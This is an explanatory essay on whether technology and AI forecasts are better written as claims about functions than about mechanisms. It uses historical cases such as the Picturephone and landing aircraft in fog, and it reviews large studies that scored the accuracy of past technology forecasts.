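# Should AI forecasts predict capabilities and functions rather than mechanisms?

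## What is the difference between predicting a function and predicting a mechanism?

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what machines and techniques will exist, what they will be able to do, and when. Armies, firms and governments have done it systematically since the Second World War, mostly to decide which research to fund. A forecaster can predict a function, meaning what a technology will be able to do by whatever means, or a mechanism, meaning how it will be done, such as the component, design, material or algorithm. People who write about artificial intelligence usually call a function a "capability". Forecasts tend to mix functions with mechanisms, and many disputes over whether an old forecast came true are about which of the two to score.

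Take the video telephone, which engineers and journalists predicted for the better part of a century before most people had one. Someone in 1970 could have written the forecast like this:

- As a component: by 1980, three pairs of copper wire with an amplifier every mile will carry moving pictures between telephones.
- As a complete system: by 1980, a telephone company will offer a desk set with a camera and a screen that works through its own exchanges.
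- As a function: by 1980, two people in different cities will be able to see each other while they talk.
- As an impact: by 1980, video calls will have replaced a large part of business travel.

AT&T, the American telephone company, launched just such a set in 1970 and called it the Picturephone. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. So the wires worked and the set was on the market, but the function was only partly available. From 1964, people could use public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington to see someone in another city, for up to $27 per three minutes. AT&T had closed the booths by 1968, and the 1970 set came without a long-distance service. The impact took longer still. A Marriott Hotels spokesman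 told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that people had expected videoconferencing to cut into business travel nine years earlier, and that it hadn't.

Video calling did become ordinary in the end, by way of smartphones, the internet and software that compresses the picture, none of which appears in the copper-wire version of the forecast. The *Invention & Technology* essay came too early for that, and its writer, having watched one device after another fail to sell, concluded that most people simply don't want to see the person they are talking to. That was a verdict on the function, drawn from the failure of particular machines. (One story like this, picked because everybody knows how it ended, is no guide to which sort of claim forecasters usually get right.)

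### Four levels of claim

Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory met the same ambiguity in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), when they set out to score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of roughly 2020. They point out that a "technology" forecast can be about at least three things: a component, which is useless until an engineer builds it into something larger; an integrated system that a soldier operates; or an "ultimate capability", which is the usefulness that some system will deliver, though the forecaster may not specify which system.

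Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts of both mechanisms and functions. "A tank munition will be laser-guided" is mostly about a component. The forecast that swarms of armed drones will be able to destroy numerous ground targets is much closer to a capability, though it still specifies drones. Kott and Perconti and their assessors treated every statement as being about some system, which the forecaster had identified either by its features or by what it could do. That was a sensible way to assess 81 vaguely worded statements, but they did not sort the statements into functions and mechanisms, so their results combine the two.

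They deliberately left out a fourth level, impact. How widely an army adopts a weapon, and what difference the weapon makes, depend on whether a war breaks out, and they did not want to mark a technology forecaster down for failing to predict politics.

In these terms, a component claim is a mechanism claim and an ultimate-capability claim is a function claim. A system claim can be either, depending on whether it describes the system by its function ("a machine that can scout ahead of the troops") or by its mechanism ("an aircraft with tilting rotors").

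The same ladder works for AI. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at an event that Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) records in full that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Programmers would still decide what the software was for and judge whether its design was secure. By his own account many listeners took him to mean that nine programmers in ten would be out of work. Early in 2026, talking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he tried to pull the different claims apart. With some rearrangement, what he described fits the four levels:

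- As a component: reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, will go on improving results as developers put more training into it.
- As a complete system: a company will sell a language-model agent that programmers can set to work on their own code.
- As a function: AI will be able to do 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up the computers, testing the features and writing the memos.
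- As an impact: demand for software engineers will fall by 90 percent.

Amodei thinks demand for engineers will fall, but only well after AI automates today's tasks, since engineers could move up to managing the work. His original prediction about 90 percent of the code mixes function with impact, because what AI is writing depends on both what it can write and who uses it. He treats these as two curves, one for the models' capability and a slightly later one for their spread through the economy. Patel doubted this and suggested that people blame slow adoption when the model can't do the job. Settling this disagreement requires testing what the models can do separately from how widely they are used.

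Patel also said in the same conversation that compilers already write all the lines of software, which raises a bigger problem for the distinction between functions and mechanisms. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run, so if you count machine instructions, computers took over coding decades ago. Whether something is a function or a mechanism depends on who is asking. "A language model writes the code" is a mechanism to an employer who wants a working payroll system and would be just as happy with a contractor or off-the-shelf software. To someone designing chips to run language models, it is the function, and the mechanism is the chip's memory and arithmetic circuits. More careful definitions won't remove this dependence, so a forecaster can separate function from mechanism only by naming the user and the result that user wants.

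### The substitution test

Once the user and the result are fixed, we can test whether a claim predicts a mechanism by asking if it would still count as true were somebody to reach the result by a method nobody expected. If it wouldn't, the claim includes some mechanism, perhaps in a single adjective.

A forecast that specifies a mechanism can be false even if the function is achieved. A forecast of a laser-guided tank shell would be false if the shell used satellite navigation instead, even if it hit its target just as reliably. Parallel Forecast's guide *Best practices for question writing* includes the question of when there will be a superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds "using no hardcoded knowledge". "Superhuman" describes a function and "using no hardcoded knowledge" describes a mechanism, so a program full of hand-written rules would not qualify even if it beat every human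 alive. In 1948, the AT&T engineer Harold Osborne imagined that everyone would carry a watch-like device, with ten buttons on the front and a screen on the back, for seeing and hearing a friend anywhere in the world. His prediction about seeing the friend holds up, but the details of the watch and its ten buttons do not.

Impact claims also pass the test. A forecast that business travel will fall is true whether the cause is video calls or the price of fuel. So it helps to ask also whether the claim could turn out false even though the technology works exactly as hoped. If it could, it is at least partly a claim about impact.

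Much of the argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, is about whether its definition should pass the substitution test. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions and firmly favoured defining AGI by function, or "capabilities, not processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. By that standard they like OpenAI's wording, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They object to a 1997 definition that required systems to rival the human brain in complexity, since language models had advanced a lot without learning as people do. They also separate function from impact by basing the definition on potential rather than deployment, because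 laws and customs can keep a capable system out of use.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that such a framework assumes the mechanism is secondary. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that a list of capabilities is never complete, and that a large enough bundle of narrow skills might satisfy every item without being what anyone meant by general intelligence. It also criticizes definitions that require one underlying mechanism, calling them "aspirations". The objection to bundles seems right about the meaning of "intelligence", but it matters to a forecaster only if a bundle of narrow skills would fail at tasks nobody thought to list. That is itself a claim about function, which someone could write down and check.

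### What it takes to score a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future made before the outcome is known. To score it, a judge needs a date and a set of resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether the event happened. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting site Metaculus recommend a test credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant who saw the future say definitely whether the criteria had been met? It is hard to apply this test to "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because nobody has said how to tell the goals its creators supplied from any others. Even a precisely worded question can resolve in a way its writer didn't intend. Parallel Forecast imagines a question on whether a government will nationalise an AI lab. If the United States nationalised Ford, a judge would have to answer yes,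 because Ford does research on self-driving cars.

Kott and Perconti had to write their scoring rule twenty years after the forecasters had finished. They counted a technology as real if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the actual system and qualified it through tests, was offering it for sale, or was using it, even if only experimentally. Ten senior Army scientists then made 637 judgements, giving partial credit where a forecast was half right, and often had to guess what the forecaster had meant. Kott and Perconti had also turned hedged sentences ("it is possible, if research goes well, that…") into flat predictions, which made them scorable but removed the uncertainty the forecasters had expressed.

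The simplest summary of such an exercise is the hit rate, the share of scored forecasts that the judges call correct. It depends on how easy the forecasts were and how strict the judges are. The same 81 statements are 76, 81 or 89 percent correct under three different rules. The hit rate also leaves out every technology that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti themselves consider a serious gap. If forecasters give probabilities, judges can improve on the hit rate with a scoring rule such as the log score, which rewards assigning high probability to what happened. They need many forecasts to do this, because a single miss does not refute someone who said 70 percent.

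Amodei's 90 percent shows how much work the criteria do. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared a little over seven months after the forecast, judged it probably false. A minority of teams at Anthropic had reached about 90 percent of the code they merged into shared projects, but the company average looked more like half. Count every useful scrap, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, and the figure moved back towards 90. The Information took "all code" to mean the whole industry's and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, which gave the forecast an F and put the AI share at about 40 percent. (This is hardly a measurement.)

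By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was quoting Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that 90 percent might well be true of all the code written that day. It added that the share of lines was too simple a measure of what had changed, because much of this code was for software nobody would otherwise have written. Amodei's forecast gave a date and made no claim about mechanism, but it did not specify whose code or which code it meant, so leaving out the mechanism does not by itself make a forecast testable.

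A forecast is robust if it stays true across many different ways the world could go, and falsifiable if some observation by a stated date would show it to be wrong. "AI will get better at programming" is very robust but barely falsifiable, because it has no date or threshold. "By the end of 2027 a model trained in such-and-such a way will finish such-and-such a task" is falsifiable but less robust, because a change in training methods could make it false. A forecast can also be both fairly robust and fairly falsifiable, as in "Two people in different cities will be able to see each other while they talk, for less than the price of a cinema ticket, by 2010."

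### Why a planner should care

The wording of a forecast determines what people prepare for, sometimes decades ahead. Kott and Perconti note that a big American weapons programme can take about two decades to go from concept to first use, often after ten or more years of basic research. An army that guesses wrong may have to fight a better-equipped enemy.

The dates people argue about are much closer for AI, so the wording matters more. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the time to the median forecast (the date by which someone thinks it as likely as not) for a person who expects it within a few years. The blog's own demanding definition of fully automated AI research is that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its rate of progress would drop by less than a quarter. AI Futures Project's *AI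 Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone called the Automated Coder, which means full automation of coding. Both are claims about function, but an AI could do all the coding while people still chose which experiments to run, so a government that confused the dates for the two might be off by years.

For public policy, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the AGI threshold and watching three specific capabilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. An official protecting a power grid from attack has little reason to care what kind of program finds the weak point.

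Other people need more than a forecast of function. A student deciding whether to train as a programmer needs the impact claim, and even an accurate forecast of function could badly mislead them. Some planners need the mechanism. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had had a team from the start looking inside its models to find out why they do what they do. Researchers build tools for this work to fit a particular kind of network, and even a good forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2030 won't help them judge whether those tools will still fit.

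## Why might functions be easier to predict than the means of achieving them?

The argument for predicting functions is older than the electronic computer. The sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan (1937) made a version of it in *The prediction of inventions*, part of a report to the US government on where technology was heading. He had written his master's thesis on successful prophecies of the past. He thought that inventions grow by small additions, much as species do, and rejected histories in which a lone genius produces one out of nowhere.

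If inventions grow gradually, a forecaster can predict some of them. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, a history of this early work, quotes Gilfillan as expecting a "high average of success" from prediction. Godin also describes Gilfillan's idea of "functionally equivalent inventions", which bears more directly on functions. The term covers cases where people find the same solution at about the same time, or reach the same goal by different means.

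Gilfillan's colleague William Ogburn helped compile a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. If two people independently invented the same device, its mechanism was in some sense predictable, as well as its function. But functions are easier to predict than mechanisms when people reach the same goal by different means. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, published on The Technium, doesn't distinguish these cases when it claims that if we replayed history "the same abstracted inventions would arise again". That may well be true, but its significance depends largely on how much detail you have to remove before the two histories match.

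By 1964, in *Invention and the Patent System*, Gilfillan was treating it as a social principle that many people usually pursue the same goal at once, some by identical methods and some by "unlike but also feasible" ones.

Landing an aeroplane in fog was a goal of this kind between the wars. Some people worked on sensitive altimeters and others on radio signals that the pilot could hear. Time's *Fog Eye* describes a plan by the radio inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. to let the pilot "see" the hidden field using three radio compass stations, a television transmitter and an accurate model of the airport. Somebody else proposed using high-voltage discharges to make the fog drop out of the air. Rowe (1929), in *Flying and Landing in Fog*, pointed out that a satisfactory helicopter would reduce fog to a nuisance, since fog was dangerous because aeroplanes had to keep moving forward to stay up. *Aircraft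 Invention* (New Zealand Herald, August 1937) reported that the US Army had perfected a device for landing aeroplanes in fog or darkness with nobody at the controls. The Army withheld the details, so readers learned what the device did but not how it worked.

Airliners eventually landed in fog by following radio beams, using cockpit instruments and later autopilots, although the Royal Air Force also cleared fog from some runways during the Second World War by burning petrol beside them. Someone in 1930 could have correctly predicted that airliners would one day land in fog, but would probably have been wrong if they had also picked one of the methods above. Even a prediction that it would be done "by radio" would have left open which of several different schemes would be used.

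### Leaving the means out

Joseph Martino, an American engineer and Air Force officer, wrote a standard textbook, *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making*. In his account, a technological forecast predicts the characteristics of useful machines, procedures or techniques, such as the speed of an aircraft or the power of an engine, and need not include how anyone will achieve them. One reason to leave this out is that forecasters often go wrong by studying a single technical approach and missing the rival that overtakes it. Another is that forecasters can't be expected to describe the mechanism in full. Anyone who could have specified in 1930 how an airliner would land itself forty years later would have nearly invented the equipment.

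Martino's rule lets forecasters leave out the mechanism but doesn't require them to. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* uses a wider definition, which covers the invention, dimensions and rate of spread of a machine or material as well as its performance. A forecast can also be numerical without being about a function. People often cite the number of transistors on a chip as a performance level, but to anyone except a chip designer it describes the inside of the machine. Even so, the convention made it respectable to extend a performance curve without knowing what would keep it going.

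Functional analysis, a branch of engineering design, offers a more systematic way to keep the means out of a forecast. It describes what an object does with a verb and a noun, the noun being the material, energy or signal that the object acts on. *Functional technology foresight* (Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a drinking glass. The glass has two main functions, to contain liquid and to limit the amount to a mouthful or two, so that you can lift it easily. Its secondary functions, which distinguish a good glass from a bad one, are to stand steady, fit the hand and the lips, and guide the liquid into the mouth. None of these functions requires the vessel to be made of glass, but a square one will spill at the corners, so a sufficiently detailed statement of the function excludes some mechanisms.

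In forecasting, thinking about functions is meant to make experts less attached to the designs they know. Apreda and colleagues complain that when experts search patents by keyword, their own knowledge limits the search, so they miss unfamiliar solutions. A search for "make hole" might find a laser that a search for "drill" would miss. The team therefore uses software to extract descriptions of functions from patents, and compares recent patents with the whole collection to find what is new.

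Thinking about known means has sometimes led clever people astray. The Technium quotes Arthur C. Clarke on the philosopher Auguste Comte, who thought that nobody could ever know anything definite about the stars beyond a few basics. Within half a century of his death, astronomers were working almost entirely on astrophysics, thanks to the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours. Clarke didn't blame Comte, because he thought no one could have imagined the spectroscope. But Comte had concluded that there was no way to study the stars because he couldn't think of one, and a habit of asking about functions first might have made him more careful.

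Still, finding more candidate routes doesn't show that one of them will work by a given date. Apreda and colleagues say that the standard picture of technological replacement, in which an old design levels off as a new one takes over, has little power to predict when the switch will come. They think functions can help with this, provided the list of functions is accurate and complete. Such a list is hard to make for a drinking glass, and much harder for a technology that nobody has built.

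### What the probabilities prove

The argument has a simple core that doesn't depend on any history. Suppose there are three ways in which some function could arrive by 2035, and call them routes A, B and C. Only one of them can get there first. A forecaster gives A a 35 percent chance of being first to deliver the function by the deadline, B 20 percent and C 15 percent. Since these outcomes exclude one another, their probabilities add up:

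0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70

The forecaster should therefore expect the function to arrive, with a probability of 70 percent. But no single route is likely to deliver it first, since even the most likely one has only a 35 percent chance. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a route nobody has thought of delivers it first, the function's probability rises to 75 percent, while the probabilities of the three named routes stay the same.

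Suppose the forecaster then learns that route A won't be the one that succeeds. The function is achieved in 35 of the remaining 65 points of probability, so its chance drops from 70 to about 54 percent. Anyone who predicted that route A would achieve the function is now wrong.

A claim about a function is never less probable than the same claim with a mechanism added. "An airliner will land in fog by radio" can't be true unless an airliner lands in fog. The comparison holds only if both claims have the same date and standard of performance. Many mechanism claims are much more probable than many unrelated function claims. For example, "next year's telephones will contain lithium batteries" is a safer bet than "by 2035 doctors will be able to cure every cancer".

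The size of the gain also depends on what the percentages represent. If 35, 20 and 15 percent are instead the chances that each route works at all, more than one might work, and adding the percentages counts some futures more than once. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.85), or about 56 percent. If they all need the same missing part, and B and C could work only if A does too, the chance is just 35 percent, the same as for A alone. A forecaster who counts routes without asking whether they could all fail together will be overconfident about the function.

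Ogburn made a similar argument about the impacts of inventions. According to Godin, he held that when several inventions push a social institution in the same direction, the institution will probably move that way. He conceded that an opposing tendency could cancel the effect. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it lacks the logical guarantee of the argument about functions. Landing in fog by radio is by definition a way of landing in fog, but landing in fog doesn't by itself fill winter flights with passengers.

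Nor do the probabilities show that someone who predicts functions has more skill. A person who knows nothing about aviation can get a high hit rate by making claims wide enough. The encyclopedia entry *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic* is severe about the extreme case, and says that predictions too broad ever to be found incorrect "merit no consideration". And the more probable claim may be the less useful one. National Academies judge a forecast by whether people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it. An airport deciding in 1930 whether to buy radio masts would have gained little from hearing that fog would be beaten somehow. (How to score the three-route forecast fairly is a separate problem.)

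### Why a blocked route gets replaced

Each route's chance of success, which has so far been treated as fixed, depends partly on how much effort people put into it. Airlines competing with trains had to keep to a timetable, and this pressure turned years of speculation about landing in fog into practical work. The airlines wanted their aeroplanes to arrive, and if one method had failed they would have paid for another. Because people fund and compete over the function, some of the effort going into a route moves elsewhere when that route closes.

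In the example, a careful forecaster's 20 percent for route B should already account for the possibility that A fails and its engineers move to B. A forecaster who judges B by its present budget will set the probabilities of both B and the function too low.

A patent legally blocks one route to a function. In Gilfillan's account, latecomers who don't want to pay royalties, and can't get the patent overturned, look for an equivalent invention that does the same job. They start looking once the first inventor makes the idea known. Gilfillan also thought that most inventions, at any given time, are inferior ways of doing something or ways of doing something not worth doing. If so, a forecaster who picks a mechanism from the new inventions at the patent office will usually choose one that won't succeed, even when the function is sure to be achieved.

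There are real objections to the argument from demand. Ogburn, who was friendly to the general approach, denied that demand directs invention. He argued that many inventions come about by accident and that demand only decides whether anyone uses them. The sociologist Robert Merton thought Gilfillan's account too deterministic and gave more weight to lucky discovery. Some functions also arrive before anyone has thought to want them. Kelly's example is nuclear fission. Before 1939, even a scientist would have thought it absurd that banging two pieces of special metal together could release the energy of ten thousand tons of coal. A forecaster who began with a list of what people needed would never have predicted it. So the argument works best for functions that people already want, and is little help in estimating how many surprises there will be.

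### Functions that people wanted and didn't get

A forecast can fail even when people want the function it predicts. *The Perils of Prediction*, a chapter of the book *Future Hype*, describes one such failure, a 1950 vision of life in 2000 in which family helicopters are common and influenza is no longer a complaint.

Influenza is a harder case for the view that functions are easier to predict than mechanisms. The forecast doesn't specify a drug or vaccine, nearly everyone would like it to come true, and governments and companies have worked on the problem for decades. But the virus keeps changing, which makes vaccines of quite different designs less effective, so the different approaches tend to fail together. Family helicopters are similar, if the function is to let an ordinary household fly from its own door to wherever it is going. Autogiros and winged cars would have the same problems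 with noise, price, training, and congestion when neighbors all take off at the same time in the morning.

Other functions arrived, but decades late. Gilfillan complained in 1964 that basic civilian inventions such as the voice-operated typewriter and the machine that reads print were "nobody's baby". He said nobody would pay for them, though everyone would benefit, because development took so long that a 17-year patent ran out before the early inventors earned anything. Phones now commonly perform both functions. A 1964 forecast of them would have been right if it gave no date, but wrong if it said "by 1975".

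Facsimile transmission was supposed to let a radio set print a newspaper in your living room. The 1937 government report that contained Gilfillan's chapter listed it among 13 inventions that "may soon be widely used", according to Science News's *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937). Ten years later Ogburn had doubts. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reprints his observation that the radio newspaper had a cheap competitor in the newspaper printed at a central press and delivered by messenger or post. Gilfillan still had the radio newspaper on his list of neglected inventions in 1964, but it never caught on. As the argument from demand predicts, people did eventually get their news at home without a delivery boy, through the internet, but this took half a century because the existing method was good enough.

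These cases, like the fog case, are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often demand for a function leads to its being achieved. They do suggest asking who would pay for a function, how bad the present substitute is, and whether all the routes to it could fail for the same reason. The answers were favorable in the fog case. Airlines had the money and the motive, the substitute was to cancel the flight, and a weakness in television had no bearing on whether an altimeter would work.

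### "Capabilities, not processes"

In AI, the best-known statement of the preference for functions is the definition of AGI that Morris and colleagues first posted in 2023 as *Levels of AGI*. The first of their six principles is "Capabilities, not processes," and their levels grade systems by how well they perform and how general they are. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can earn any of these grades in one narrow field or across most cognitive tasks.

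The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 as a position paper, so it argues for a proposal and doesn't report an experiment. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* raised objections in 2025 and 2026, and the proposal is still in dispute. Morris and colleagues offered no evidence that forecasters predict capabilities better than methods, and it would be a mistake to cite the principle as if they had.

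Their general grades also have a drawback for forecasters that the slogan leaves out. Leaving the process open makes a claim more probable, but requiring competence at most tasks makes it less probable because, like naming a route, it adds conditions. If a milestone needs ten separate abilities, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of arriving by 2035, the chance of getting all ten is about 35 percent, which is no better than naming the favourite route in the earlier example. The real penalty is probably smaller, since the grades require most tasks rather than all of them, and one improvement to a general-purpose model tends to raise many abilities together. This correlation makes it more likely that all the required abilities arrive, although correlation between routes makes it less likely that at least one of them succeeds.

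## What do large studies of past technology forecasts show?

The stories about fog and radio newspapers were hand-picked, and someone with the opposite view could have picked others. A few researchers have instead collected old forecasts in bulk and measured how often they came true and which kinds did better. None of these studies was designed to compare function claims with mechanism claims, although one team may have done so in passing.

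### Mostly under half

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects with what actually happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, even though a prediction can count as "on the way" for decades.

Wise also found that general technical expertise helped weakly at best, and that expertise in the particular subject of the forecast didn't help. This counts against the view that forecasters need to understand mechanisms, because the specialists presumably understood them best. But specialists may attempt harder predictions, in which case similar hit rates could hide an advantage.

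The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports a panel's ratings of all 100, and Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) describes the procedure. Eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that it hadn't happened yet. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, so it could pass even if half the panel said it hadn't happened yet, as long as the other half rated it 1.

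About 45 percent of the 100 forecasts passed. This surprised the futurist Andy Hines, who had earlier found that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67 percent accurate, so he assessed the 100 himself. He judged 49 percent accurate and another 25 percent close.

It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, there is no baseline, such as a 1967 poll of experts on the same 100 items. But he thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates.

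Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field got above about half. He attributes this to the steady improvement and falling prices of computing and communications equipment, which anyone could see in 1967 and which continued. He didn't separate forecasts of functions from forecasts of mechanisms, though the list has plenty of both.

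### Whether and when

The Tauri Group, an American consulting firm whose forecasting team later became part of BryceTech, ran the biggest programme of this kind. In 2011 it analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). In a larger follow-up in 2012, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

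Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so it succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

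The team recorded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, the forecasting method and the horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But expert forecasts had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened, whether or not they happened on time. Fye and colleagues concluded that asking experts is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. So a forecaster may correctly predict that a function is coming and still fail by this rule because the date is wrong.

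To learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study limited to horizons of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents dating from the 1960s to 2000 and checked 435 of them against what happened. They include 128 forecasts about technology, as well as others about population, the economy and the environment. By the same 30 percent rule, 35 percent of the 435 succeeded.

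Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 48 percent of 80. Then came qualitative trend analysis at 41 percent, models at 38 and scenarios at 30. Expert sourcing managed 16 percent of 61. This looks like a strong argument for trends over experts, until you see where the forecasts came from. All but one of the expert forecasts come from a single RAND report of 1964 by Gordon and Helmer. The trend forecasts come mainly from three documents, with very different success rates:

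- NASA's *Outlook for Space*: 68 percent.
- A United Nations study of urban and rural population: 42.5 percent.
- The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Agriculture: Toward 2000*: 20 percent.

These all used the same method, but the gap between the best and worst of them is wider than the gap between trend forecasts and expert forecasts. Also, half of the trend forecasts are about the size of urban and rural populations, which involves no device whose mechanism a forecaster could get wrong.

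The sequel doesn't support the idea that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen, either. After Mullins removed 12 extreme cases, 52 of the 78 trend forecasts described events that had happened at some point, compared with 19 of the 58 expert forecasts. Perhaps this is only because Gordon and Helmer's experts were unusually adventurous, but it's impossible to tell from one document.

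### Better than guessing?

Mullins tried to supply the baseline that Albright's study lacked, by working out how often an uninformed guess would succeed. The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any one of 59 years. For a forecast with a horizon of *t* years, the 30 percent rule accepts the predicted year and 0.3*t* years on each side, so the chance of success is

(1 + 2 × 0.3*t*) / 59

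The guesser's chance of success is 7/59, or about 12 percent, for a ten-year forecast and 19/59, or about 32 percent, for a thirty-year forecast. The average over horizons from one to 36 years is 21 percent.

Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, but this overstates the performance of the experts, whose success rate in this comparison was 17 percent. The statistical test checked only whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that the method is better. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the random-guess models in both studies unconvincing. One problem with the model in this comparison is that it assumes the event will happen sometime in the 59 years. Kahn and Wiener's list included human hibernation, and a sensible guesser would have allowed for the possibility that it never happens.

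On Mullins's own assumptions, the formula also shows that forecasts get closer to chance as the horizon lengthens, although Mullins concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another. The success rates were 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that, but the rule gives longer forecasts a wider target. Ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as Mullins's guesser would have. The guesser would succeed 27 percent of the time at 25 years and 32 percent at 30, not far below the 36 percent for the long forecasts.

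### An attribute called "prediction type"

One of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, which New Space Economy calls "prediction type", might be directly relevant to functions and mechanisms. The other eight are the forecast's method, time horizon, field, source, geographic focus and publication type, and the technology's maturity and complexity.

Neither New Space Economy nor the abstract of the 2013 article defines "prediction type." If it separates forecasts of performance from forecasts of design, the team ran something close to a direct test and found no significant difference. But it could also separate forecasts of a technology's first appearance from forecasts of its arrival on the market, or numerical forecasts from forecasts of events. Mullins used only six attributes in 2018, and prediction type wasn't one of them. Unless the term means performance against design,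 the team's result isn't evidence for or against function claims.

Even on the favourable reading, the result would be weak evidence that the distinction between function and mechanism doesn't matter. Suppose the 300 forecasts divided evenly, and function claims really succeed 40 percent of the time and mechanism claims 30 percent. That difference would be worth knowing about, but with 150 forecasts on each side, an ordinary significance test would fail to detect it more than half the time.

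A better test would randomly assign forecasters to predict either the functions or the mechanisms of the same technologies, then see which forecasts were more accurate. Open Philanthropy describes such prospective experiments as the ideal way to study long-range forecasting, but notes that each one takes at least ten years. It thinks very few existing studies allow confident conclusions about what made a forecast accurate.

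### How 14 percent and 76 percent can both be right

Kott and Perconti's 81 military forecasts had horizons of 20 to 30 years, and their average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. That is more than five times the success rate of Fye and colleagues' long-term forecasts. The studies differ in what they scored and in what they accepted as success:

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
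|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | True, or on the way to being true | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations for the year 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on many subjects | The same 30% rule | 35% |
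| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for about 2020 | Built and tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies score technologies that arrive early. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed in 2020 or earlier. Under the 30 percent rule, a forecast fails if the event comes too soon. For a 1995 forecast about 2020, the event has to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If the forecast was about a kind of drone that armies were already flying in 2005, Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true and Fye and colleagues would call it a failure.

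There is an extreme case in Mullins's sample. Gordon and Helmer's report of 1964 predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. The analysts supposed that they must be misreading the forecast. (One of the 12 cases that Mullins removed as outliers has exactly these dates and an error of 42 years.)

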